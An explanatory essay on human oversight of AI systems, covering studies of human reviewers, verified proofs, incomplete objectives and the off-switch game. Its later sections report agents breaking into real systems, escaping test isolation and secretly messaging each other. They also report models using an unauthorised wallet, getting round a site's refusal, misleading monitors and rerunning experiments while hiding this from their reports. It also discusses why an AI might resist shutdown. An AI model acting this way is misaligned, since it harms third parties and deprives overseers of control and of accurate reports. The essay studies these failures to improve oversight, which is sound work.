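The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 realistic case descriptions. Groups that combined people and AI systems did better than either alone because the two made different errors, which cancelled out. These groups involved no supervision, but the result supports Baum and Laux's view that an overseer's judgement should be at least partly independent of the system.

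Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the system proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For certain tasks, limiting people's choices made the combined decisions more accurate. Because the person does not monitor every action, this result supports setting limits in advance and using human judgement where the system is uncertain.

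People have also corrected machines outside the laboratory. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine cites child-welfare experts who corrected wrong algorithmic advice and drivers who stepped in when their autonomous car was getting into danger. But the same article reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

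### Reviewers and discrimination

Lawmakers often rely on human oversight to prevent discrimination, but someone who sees one case at a time may be unable to prevent it. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024).

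The researchers first had 528 people add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it. These people served as the applicants, and the professionals chose one from each of 12 pairs. Professionals from human resources earned more if the person they hired had done more sums, and those from banking earned more if their borrower had repaid more. About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.

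The professionals were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. That preference disappeared among users of the fair system, while users of the generic system favoured men. The fair system did not remove bias by nationality.

Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine, rather than automation bias. Even when the system graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The advice still shifted their choices, and an influence too weak to decide most individual cases can produce discrimination across many of them.

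The payment rules complicate the result because they gave most participants a financial reason to accept discriminatory advice. These participants would have earned significantly more by always following either system than they did from their own choices. But employers and banks create similar incentives. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system.

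Two American studies found racial bias in decisions people made with algorithmic advice. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which 528 people screened candidates for 16 jobs. Their choices reflected the racial bias in simulated AI recommendations, even when that bias was moderate. In Green and Chen's first experiment, the bias came partly from how people used the model's risk scores. When the model rated a defendant as riskier than unaided participants did, the ratings of people who saw its prediction were 68% of the way from the unaided ratings to the model's for Black defendants, but only 54% for white defendants. One reason may be that people counted prior convictions again after the model had already included them.

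A reviewer could find each of these decisions reasonable and miss the pattern across them. The Joint Research Centre's own summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends continuously monitoring outcomes and giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. This would be asynchronous oversight, like the finance manager's monthly sample of payments.

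### Can oversight rules legitimise flawed systems?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that oversight requirements can do harm. Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world, many of which restrict fully automated decisions or call for human discretion. If people cannot reliably catch a system's errors, requiring them to do so does not make the system safe. The requirement may also let a government agency justify using a system it should have rejected by pointing to the person nominally in charge. Green therefore wanted institutions to show that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so.

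Sterz and colleagues also review the criticism that organisations often adopt AI to overcome the imperfections of human judgement, then appoint people with those same imperfections to oversee it.

One reply is that the experiments mostly measure ordinary accuracy, while oversight rules are also meant to prevent rare and serious harm. This is a fair point about the evidence, but research on vigilance gives little reason to expect people to do better with rare faults. A more promising reply is to specify what a person needs in order to oversee a system effectively. Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions:

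- **Causal power.** The person can change what the system does or what follows from it. A broken stop button does not count, and neither do objections that the organisation ignores by default.
- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a remedy.
- **Self-control.** The person can decide on an action and carry it out, which requires attention and a clear head.
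- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other interests.

They argue that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, and that an effective overseer must also meet the fourth.

The conditions also help explain the failures in the experiments. Green and Chen's participants could change every prediction but lacked the knowledge to do it well. The person watching a fleet of cars may have the knowledge and the controls but be unable to keep paying attention. In the Joint Research Centre's study, participants were paid for picking strong performers, which competed with the intention to prevent discrimination. Improving one condition can weaken another. For example, if overseers have to write a report every time they override the system, they may pay more attention but override less often than they should.

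Gaube and colleagues turn these conditions into questions for an organisation. Do overseers have the right information, can they notice the important signals in it, and do they interpret them correctly? Can they act, and is a useful intervention available in time? Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and they divide the work between three layers. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct one patient's report, a developer might check whether the system is becoming less accurate across many patients, and a compliance officer might order the developer to retrain it.

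They tried a template based on this framework in hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, they found that each of two overseers might leave a problem to the other. This shows that the template can expose weaknesses in a plan, but it doesn't yet show that organisations using it cause less harm.

Both proposals give a test that an oversight arrangement can fail, which a bare requirement for "a human" does not. Neither settles how much knowledge or attention is enough, which Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave to the context. Gaube and colleagues also accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of several AI agents, which may need guardrails set before deployment. Green's demand for evidence therefore still applies to each arrangement.

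### Does supervising agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues argue in a 2026 position paper that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising AI wears supervisors down. The paper contains no new experiments, so the claim depends on other people's studies and on an argument about how the effects combine.

Studies that Mitchell and colleagues cite found that experienced developers trusted a coding agent to follow its stated plan and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other users mistook fluent writing or the presence of citations for accuracy. Initial evidence from brain recordings suggests that people who write essays with a language model have reduced brain connectivity, and some developers report that checking an agent's work is mentally dulling. Much of this evidence concerns people who use AI to do a task. Mitchell and colleagues apply it to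 oversight because the user of an agent usually has to supervise it as well, and may stop paying attention after repeated requests for approval. But to show that supervising itself erodes skill, researchers would need to follow supervisors over time and compare them with similar people who did the work themselves.

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's irony with a potential feedback loop, though they do not measure it. Developers often train systems on human approval. A tired supervisor approves a confident, easily skimmed plan without checking it, and the developer counts the approval as a success. The system then learns to produce more plans of that kind, which are even harder to scrutinise.

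They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions within a plan already under way. This difference is a good reason to expect agents to be harder to supervise, but it does not show that people cannot learn to supervise them.

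In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not see whether their feedback mattered. A filter that let them choose which conversations to focus on made the work more stimulating, but they remained unsure whether their feedback had any effect. A better interface could not fix this, because the lecturer had chosen to update the assistant with their feedback only once. The study shows that oversight can become discouraging, but it included only eight tutors and did not test their skills, so it cannot show whether they got worse at it.

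Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations rotate supervisors, enforce breaks and have people regularly do the work without AI. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether supervisors catch them. This would provide some of the evidence Green asks for. If the company in the earlier example planted 50 forged invoices and its clerks stopped only 20, it would know their catch rate was closer to 40% than 70%. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring supervisors is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results for performance reviews. Supervisors who know their scores count may also concentrate on the planted errors and overlook real ones that look different.

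## When is a human-set objective enough?

People can set a goal and leave the steps to an AI system when four conditions hold: they can reliably check whether it succeeded, it can take only a limited range of actions, its errors do little harm or can be reversed, and it works in circumstances like those in which people tested it.

Supervisors follow a system's steps mainly to find out whether the result will be right. If checking the result is a more reliable way to find out, following the steps adds little. But the check has to happen before anyone relies on the result. A company that reviews a sample of its payments each month, for example, can discover that it paid a fraudster only after the money is gone.

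Checking the result also does not show what else the system did. A payment agent could match every invoice correctly and still send the supplier list to an outsider. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, therefore advises organisations to give an agent only the tools and data its task requires.

Some errors will get past any check or limit, so how much harm they do matters. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can reschedule them, with one that emails people outside the organisation. A company can also cap its losses. If each run can lose at most 5,000 euros and someone reviews the results after every four runs, errors can cost at most 20,000 euros before a review.

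Testing helps only if the tests resemble the real work. A company that makes 300 representative test payments without an error can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. That still allows for up to 100 errors in 10,000 payments. The estimate also no longer applies once the company starts buying from countries whose invoices it never tested.

These conditions can partly replace one another. A reliable check that comes early enough lets people discard most bad results before they do any harm. It also makes testing less important, since the check works the same way on familiar and unfamiliar results. Mathematics comes closest to having such a check.

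### Finding a proof and checking it

Finding an answer can be much harder than checking it. Someone looking for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 may have to try many candidates, but can check 83 and 97 with a single multiplication. The check works whether the person who suggested them was honest, clever or lucky. However, the question has to specify what is wanted. Without the words "greater than 1", 1 and 8,051 would be a correct but useless answer.

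Computer-checked proofs rely on the same difference. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Checking a proof this way takes so many steps that mathematicians use software, most often Lean. They write the theorem and its proof in Lean's language, and Lean's core, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results.

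On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function has a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeros determine how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, so reading it at one line per second, without stopping, would take more than six months.

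Nobody had to read the whole proof to trust the result. The next day, the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) on the Lean community blog. They used four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published on 12 November in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists them: whether the theorem as written in Lean means the same as the theorem in ordinary mathematical language, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem it is supposed to prove, and whether the proof could be exploiting a bug in the kernel.

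Software did most of the verification. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Using several checkers mattered because Lean has had a bug in its logic before. Two of the checkers also have a mathematical guarantee that, if set theory is sound, they will never accept an invalid proof.

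Rubinstein also found in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden assumption in any of the 175,187 files. Rubinstein ran these checks with Claude Code, a tool made by the company behind the proof. But the results came from the checking programs, and anyone can repeat the checks with the published scripts.

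### What people still had to check

People still had to judge whether the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Buzzard shows how such a statement can go wrong, using Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a version that covers all natural numbers compiles but is false, because a, b and c can all be 0.

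Lean would expose this mistake as soon as someone tried to prove the theorem, because a false statement has no valid proof. A mistake that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous. If a faulty definition covered only some of the zeta function's zeros, an AI system might prove the resulting theorem and every checker would accept the proof, even though the real problem remained open.

For the Riemann hypothesis, people had dealt with this risk in advance. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reported a formal statement 16 months before the proof appeared, and experts in Lean and number theory vetted the version in Mathlib. Others had therefore fixed the goal before Alpöge and Claude reached it, and the comparison with Mathlib's statement would have exposed an easier substitute.

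Other theorems need more human checking. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. The amount people must read depends on the length of the statement and its definitions, not on the length of the proof.

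Readers also need to know which theorem the code proves. In October 2026 OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code, and Xena reports that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an open question since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said the code covered every main result, but a reader who heard only that Lean had checked "the proof" could easily assume it did.

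Alpöge, a mathematician, guided the search for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He worked with Claude for months and chose the ideas to combine, and Claude then went well beyond what he could do himself. His guidance may have been essential to finding the proof, but nobody has to trust his judgement to accept it. With an ordinary written proof, readers can find errors only by examining the argument. Torres reports that on the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo. Within hours, readers who examined it using AI models reported problems.

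Lean checks only whether the theorem follows from the axioms, but mathematicians also want to know why it is true. Rubinstein's working guide to the proof is already 265 pages long and still relies on 13 hypotheses that it does not prove. If the objective had been to help people understand the primes, no program could have confirmed that Claude had met it.

Even when a proof is correct, the code that contains it may be unsafe to run, so people still have to limit what the code can do. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at 13 million lines of AI-generated Lean code for Fermat's Last Theorem, he put them in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because such code could in theory delete his files. For the Riemann hypothesis, the checkers worked on an exported copy that could not run any code.

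### Research that is hard to check

Most research has no automatic check like the one Lean provides for proofs. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to a leading conference but not yet made public. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

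The agents did all the engineering, reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers still rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent tested a few possible signals for detecting changes in data, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. Its code had run correctly, but the experiments did not support that conclusion.

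The agents could ask AI reviewers for feedback. One reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, rejected every draft over fifteen rounds. It raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking their approach. Kirgis and colleagues point out that this does not prove the reviewer could recognise good research. Both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Another AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

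Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The graders might also have preferred their own approach to the question. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, they found nearly all the same failures.

An agent can reach a numerical target without achieving the goal behind it, so research with such a target can be harder to check than it looks. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI, asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better method for training AI models and compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, allowing for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's did not improve performance.

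Both models nonetheless reported scores that overstated how well their methods worked. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation could produce a good score, although their transcripts show they recognised that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol left them out of its write-up. If a useless method beats the existing one by luck in half of all runs, the best of ten runs will beat it 99.9% of the time. To catch this, a person has to know how many runs there were or test the method again independently. Owen and Bye had to check each of the models' results themselves.

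EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* describes an assessment in which 114 of 135 AI-generated papers had integrity defects and none met all the criteria scientists had set. It also notes the limits of checking only the final manuscript.

Someone who favours human-set objectives may well be right to reply that these agents were not good enough and that better ones are coming. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the capabilities are getting harder to measure. Better agents would write more good papers, but people would still need a way to tell which ones were good. Until they have one, they can leave an agent to do the parts of research they can check, such as getting an experiment to run, and judge for themselves whether the experiment answers the question.

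### A payroll agent with fixed limits

Business tasks rarely have a check as strong as Lean's, so people must rely more on limits. One case study in IMDA's framework comes from Terminal 3, a company whose AI agent runs payroll. Before each run, a person fixes the records, the pay rates and a ceiling on payments, and the agent works within these limits. Hardware enforces them, so they do not depend on the agent obeying instructions.

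IMDA generally prefers limits of this kind to instructions in a prompt. If an agent must not use a certain tool, its developers should block access to the tool, because the agent may lose track of a written rule or someone may trick it into breaking one. Kirgis and colleagues saw how weak written rules can be when they told their agents to keep within the conference's nine-page limit and both papers ran onto a tenth page. They also required 48 hours of exploration before writing, but let a second AI agent waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient, and one agent settled on its method after five hours.

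In a hypothetical payroll system, a company owes its employees 180,000 euros this month and sets a ceiling of 190,000 on what an AI agent can pay out. With only this limit, the agent can overspend by at most 10,000 euros, but it could send all the money to the wrong people. If the fixed records include each employee's bank account, the agent cannot pay a stranger. Fixed pay rates stop it from giving anyone a rise. Even with all three limits, it could misread timesheets and pay one employee for ten hours too many and another for ten too few.

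The company can find that mistake by recalculating each person's pay from the timesheets, and it can usually correct an overpayment the following month. An underpayment may be harder to put right for an employee whose rent is due. The company could reduce this risk by having a program compare the amounts with the timesheets before the money goes out, and a person would check only the amounts that don't match.

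Hardware cannot check whether the person entered the right limits. If the records still include someone who left in the spring, the agent will pay that person without exceeding any limit. Conditions also change. A system that has worked well for a year may fail in the first month of a new tax rule, so someone has to notice the change and retest the system before the next run.

IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need human approval. In this arrangement, the person gives something close to that approval in advance. If a run cannot start until the person has set the figures, that person is what Baum and Laux call a gate for the whole run, though not for any single payment. Baum and Laux suggest that limits set in advance may still work for AI agents that act too quickly, or on too large a scale, for people to correct each decision. But once a run has started, these limits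 alone don't let anyone stop a payment that falls within them. A company that needs to be able to stop such payments has to add a delay or a stop control.

### The work that remains with people

Even when an AI system does everything else, someone still has to choose a goal worth pursuing. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that chose its own research questions and wrote complete papers without research input from people. During development, the kind of research it produced changed greatly with the one or two sentences that set its research area. AI reviewers rated the papers low on novelty and generality, and the study concludes that such agents most need to improve at finding questions that matter. Watching the experiments more closely could not have made up for a poor choice of research area.

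People also have to set the limits and decide when to revise them. This can take more expertise than approving individual actions, because whoever sets a payroll ceiling has to anticipate overtime, bonuses and new staff. Revisions should take the system's results into account. If the agent reaches its ceiling every December, the manager has to find out whether a yearly bonus or an error is the cause before raising the ceiling. The goal may also need revising, since [an objective can leave out something important] even when the system meets it perfectly.

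The organisation and its people also remain answerable for what the system does. IMDA recommends dividing this responsibility explicitly, so that leaders define the permitted uses, product teams test and monitor the agent, and security teams protect it from attack. An employee who is paid the wrong amount needs to know whom to contact, and that person needs the authority to correct the error.

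## What goes wrong when people set the objective and step back?

When an AI system chooses its own steps towards a goal, the goal may leave out something people value, the system may score well without achieving what the score was meant to measure, or it may use means that nobody authorised.

Social media feeds show how a system can do exactly what it was asked and still go wrong because the goal left something out. Companies often rank posts and videos by engagement, such as clicks and watch time. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) argues that this contributes to clickbait, misinformation and addiction, because engagement doesn't capture whether a post is true or whether users think they spent their time well.

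Researchers call it reward hacking when a system satisfies a measure but not the measure's purpose. In a well-known case, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent whose task was to recreate a piece of software. The agent obtained the original, submitted a copy and received a high score.

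*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a model using unauthorised means to pursue a goal that may have been sensible. During a test, an OpenAI model needed to make a payment to complete its task, and it paid from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it.

One action can combine these failures, as when the agent broke into something to copy the software, but they need different remedies. A company might tell its payment system to avoid late payments. If the system pays disputed invoices because nobody mentioned disputes, the manager has to change the goal. If it marks invoices as paid before the money leaves, the manager needs to check the bank's records. If it covers a shortfall with money from the wages account, the company has to block the system's access to that account.

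### Why omissions become costly

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI designers with people who draft contracts, since both have to turn what they want into terms that someone can implement, and something gets lost on the way. It may seem that a small omission will do only a little harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under certain conditions, any omission eventually costs more than the system gains. Their model makes four main assumptions:

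- People care about several features of the world and always prefer more of each.
- Resources are limited, so beyond some point, more of one feature means less of another.
- The system's objective covers only some of these features and rises with each one it covers.
- The system keeps raising its score until it can go no higher.

In one of their examples, the designers of a content feed care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The value of the feed is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only ad revenue and engagement quality in the objective. The table shows how such a feed changes from invented starting values, assuming no feature can fall below zero.

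| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | System's score | Value to designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Later | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later still | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The score rises at every stage, but the value to the designers rises and then falls. In the last step, the score rises by 0.14 points while that value falls by 1.86.

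The system keeps reducing diversity because it can use the freed space and attention to raise revenue. Diversity does not count towards its score, so each trade improves the score, and the system stops only when diversity can fall no further. The designers benefit at first because they have plenty of diversity and little revenue. Near the end, the system is giving up the last of the diversity for revenue they hardly need.

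In this table, the loss stops when diversity and well-being reach zero. But well-being can become negative, for example when a feed makes people ill. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if at least one omitted feature can fall far enough, the value to the designers eventually drops below any given level. Their result assumes that any change, taken far enough, becomes either impossible or undesirable. Without that assumption, some incomplete objectives need not end badly.

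The theorem applies to systems that keep optimising. A payroll run ends when the company has paid everyone, so the system has no reason to sacrifice more of what its objective left out. The theorem matters more for systems told to raise engagement or profit, because those goals have no natural end.

### Revising the objective along the way

One remedy is to make the system leave unchanged every feature that its objective omits, so that any increase in its score is a real gain. But the designers would have to protect a large set of features that they may not be able to list, which was the original problem.

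The other remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse is to let people inspect the results at regular intervals and then keep the objective, replace it or switch the system off. An incomplete objective can be good for a while. At the start of the table, spending resources on revenue adds seven times as much value as spending them on diversity, so the designers are right to ask for revenue. When all four features reach 5, they are equally worth improving, and moving resources between them adds no more value. Designers who checked at that point would stop the system at a value of 20. If they waited until the end, the value would have fallen to 14.14.

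Revising the objective is guaranteed to help only under certain conditions. The system must not lower a feature left out of the objective any further than it needs to in order to raise one that is included. Otherwise it could destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before the first check, and the safest choice would be never to start it. People must also know at each check which features matter most, which is hard to judge for something like community well-being. Finally, the system must change the world slowly enough for people to react.

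This supports regular review more than continuous supervision, with more frequent reviews for faster systems. A monthly review may be enough for a limit on supplier payments, but not for a feed that can change what millions of people see overnight. The system also has to let people revise its objective or switch it off.

### Would a system let people switch it off?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that an AI system with almost any goal has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't reach the goal if someone switches it off first. As he put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." He was replying to people who had argued that a system would not resist unless someone programmed it to protect itself. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this disagreement into a mathematical model.

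In the game, a robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act immediately without asking the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to decide whether to allow it. The robot aims to do what is good for the person but is unsure whether the action is good.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Switching off is worth 0, and acting alone is worth

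0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

A person who never makes a mistake would allow the action when it is good and block it when it is bad, so deferring would be worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. If the person makes the wrong choice at rate e in both cases, deferring is worth

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e

Deferring therefore beats acting alone only if e is below one third. Deferring is worth 6.8 if the person has an error rate of 10%, but 2 if the person decides by tossing a coin. The reviewer in the earlier example missed 30% of harmful actions and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones. Deferring to that reviewer would be worth 6.4, so the robot should still wait for the reviewer's decision.

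The robot's confidence matters as much as the person's skill. If the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, deferring is better only if the person errs less than about 2% of the time. If the robot's confidence is justified and the person errs more often than that, the person is better off on average when the robot acts alone. But if the true probability is still 0.8 and the person errs 10% of the time, bypassing the person lowers the average result by 2.8 points per action.

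Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and gains by it whenever the action might be either good or bad. A robot that is certain what the person wants defers only if the person never errs. Deferring is sometimes wrong, and the paper gives the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because that would make it less useful, especially if it had many actions to choose from.

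The calculation above assumes that waiting has no downside and that there is only one decision. The game also makes the person's choice the robot's only source of information about what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. Their treatment of human error assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake and that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that these assumptions are typically unrealistic and works out what the robot would do for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the game to people who cannot see everything relevant. For example, a reviewer who sees only a summary may block a good action or allow a bad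 one.

A more basic objection is that the game assumes the robot's goal is to benefit the person. A system whose training rewarded it for passing tests may gain nothing from letting a person veto its actions. The game describes a system that designers could aim for, but doesn't show that they have built one. In several of the incidents that AI developers disclosed in 2026, a model wrote in its reasoning that it might not have permission, and then went ahead.

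### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

The most serious of these incidents happened during cybersecurity tests in which the testers had deliberately turned off some safeguards, so they show what AI agents can do but provide little evidence of how often they do such things in ordinary use. Similar incidents had happened before. 80,000 Hours reports that in May 2026 METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, catalogued 44 cases of agents knowingly overstepping their instructions.

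*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models entered real systems. The models had to retrieve a secret piece of information from a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Their instructions did not specify which systems they could attack.

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
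- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had a similar name to the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts, but stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Only the internal model is known to have stopped because it recognised its mistake. But when Anthropic reran that case from earlier points, the model usually carried on. The company found all four incidents afterwards by searching transcripts. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of them on 30 July. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

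Anthropic first considered the incidents closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It has since concluded that the models misread the evidence in ways that let them continue, and that they were reckless in pursuing their task. When researchers reran the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

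Better instructions would probably have stopped Opus 4.7, which attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A way to abandon the task might have prevented the Opus 4.6 case. Instructions look less reliable for Mythos 5. Anthropic believes that a firmer limit, actually cutting the tests off from the internet, would have prevented all four cases.

A person watching live could have stopped the attacks too, but each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and the person would have had to judge the actions without relying on the model's explanations. Mythos 5's claims about a simulation misled automated monitors that Anthropic tried out, which read a model's reasoning after the fact. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

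Newer models may behave better, but they still need limits. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. These rates may not carry over to real systems, because the newer models did so only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI gave agents a set of very hard cybersecurity tasks. Each agent had to find a flaw in a piece of test software and use it to retrieve an answer, without internet access or contact with agents on other tasks. But the agents found a way onto the internet, left messages for one another and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for solutions.

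Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the AI had done what it was asked to do and cheated, rather than gone rogue. That is the worry about relying on an objective alone. The agents also misunderstood how they were being scored. Most already had the right answer but believed that the scoring program would check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not, so days of further attacks did not improve their scores.

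An objective that gave agents credit for reporting "I could not solve this" would probably have reduced the pressure to cheat, though nobody has shown that this alone would have prevented the cheating. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI lists the lack of a safe way out of impossible tasks among the causes. It also found that training had rewarded similar cheating in a model behind the incident.

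Unlike the testers in the Anthropic cases, where the promised isolation did not exist, OpenAI had set limits, but the agents got round them. A limit on a capable agent therefore has to hold even when the agent is searching for gaps, and has to be tested under that condition.

People also saw parts of the problem early. In late May, one team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. After an outage in early July, security staff rebuilt the service the agents had been using, but didn't understand how far the activity went. The tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents were back online. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the runs. More people watching might not have helped much, because the leaders who responded to the outage did not hear about the warning signs. Someone with the authority to keep the tests closed needed to put the signs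 together.

### The data portals and the wallet

An agent can also overstep when nobody has asked it to attack anything. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a health research task entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*.

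Forlini describes a similar case, one of 19 that OpenAI had published by mid-October. A model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that OpenAI did not name. The site refused the model's request, but the model found a way round this. The question of whether this was ethical appeared several times in its written reasoning. An automated grader then marked some of its answers correct, so the scoring did not reliably discourage the behaviour.

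An instruction to use only public data, and to stop if a site refused access, would have made the boundary explicit. But the hospital site's refusal had already marked that boundary, and the model continued despite it. Giving the models copies of the public files and no live connection would have set a firmer limit. OpenAI has since blocked models from using the live internet during training and evaluation. A person could have supervised the work live without watching every step if the system had paused whenever a site refused access and let that person decide what to do next.

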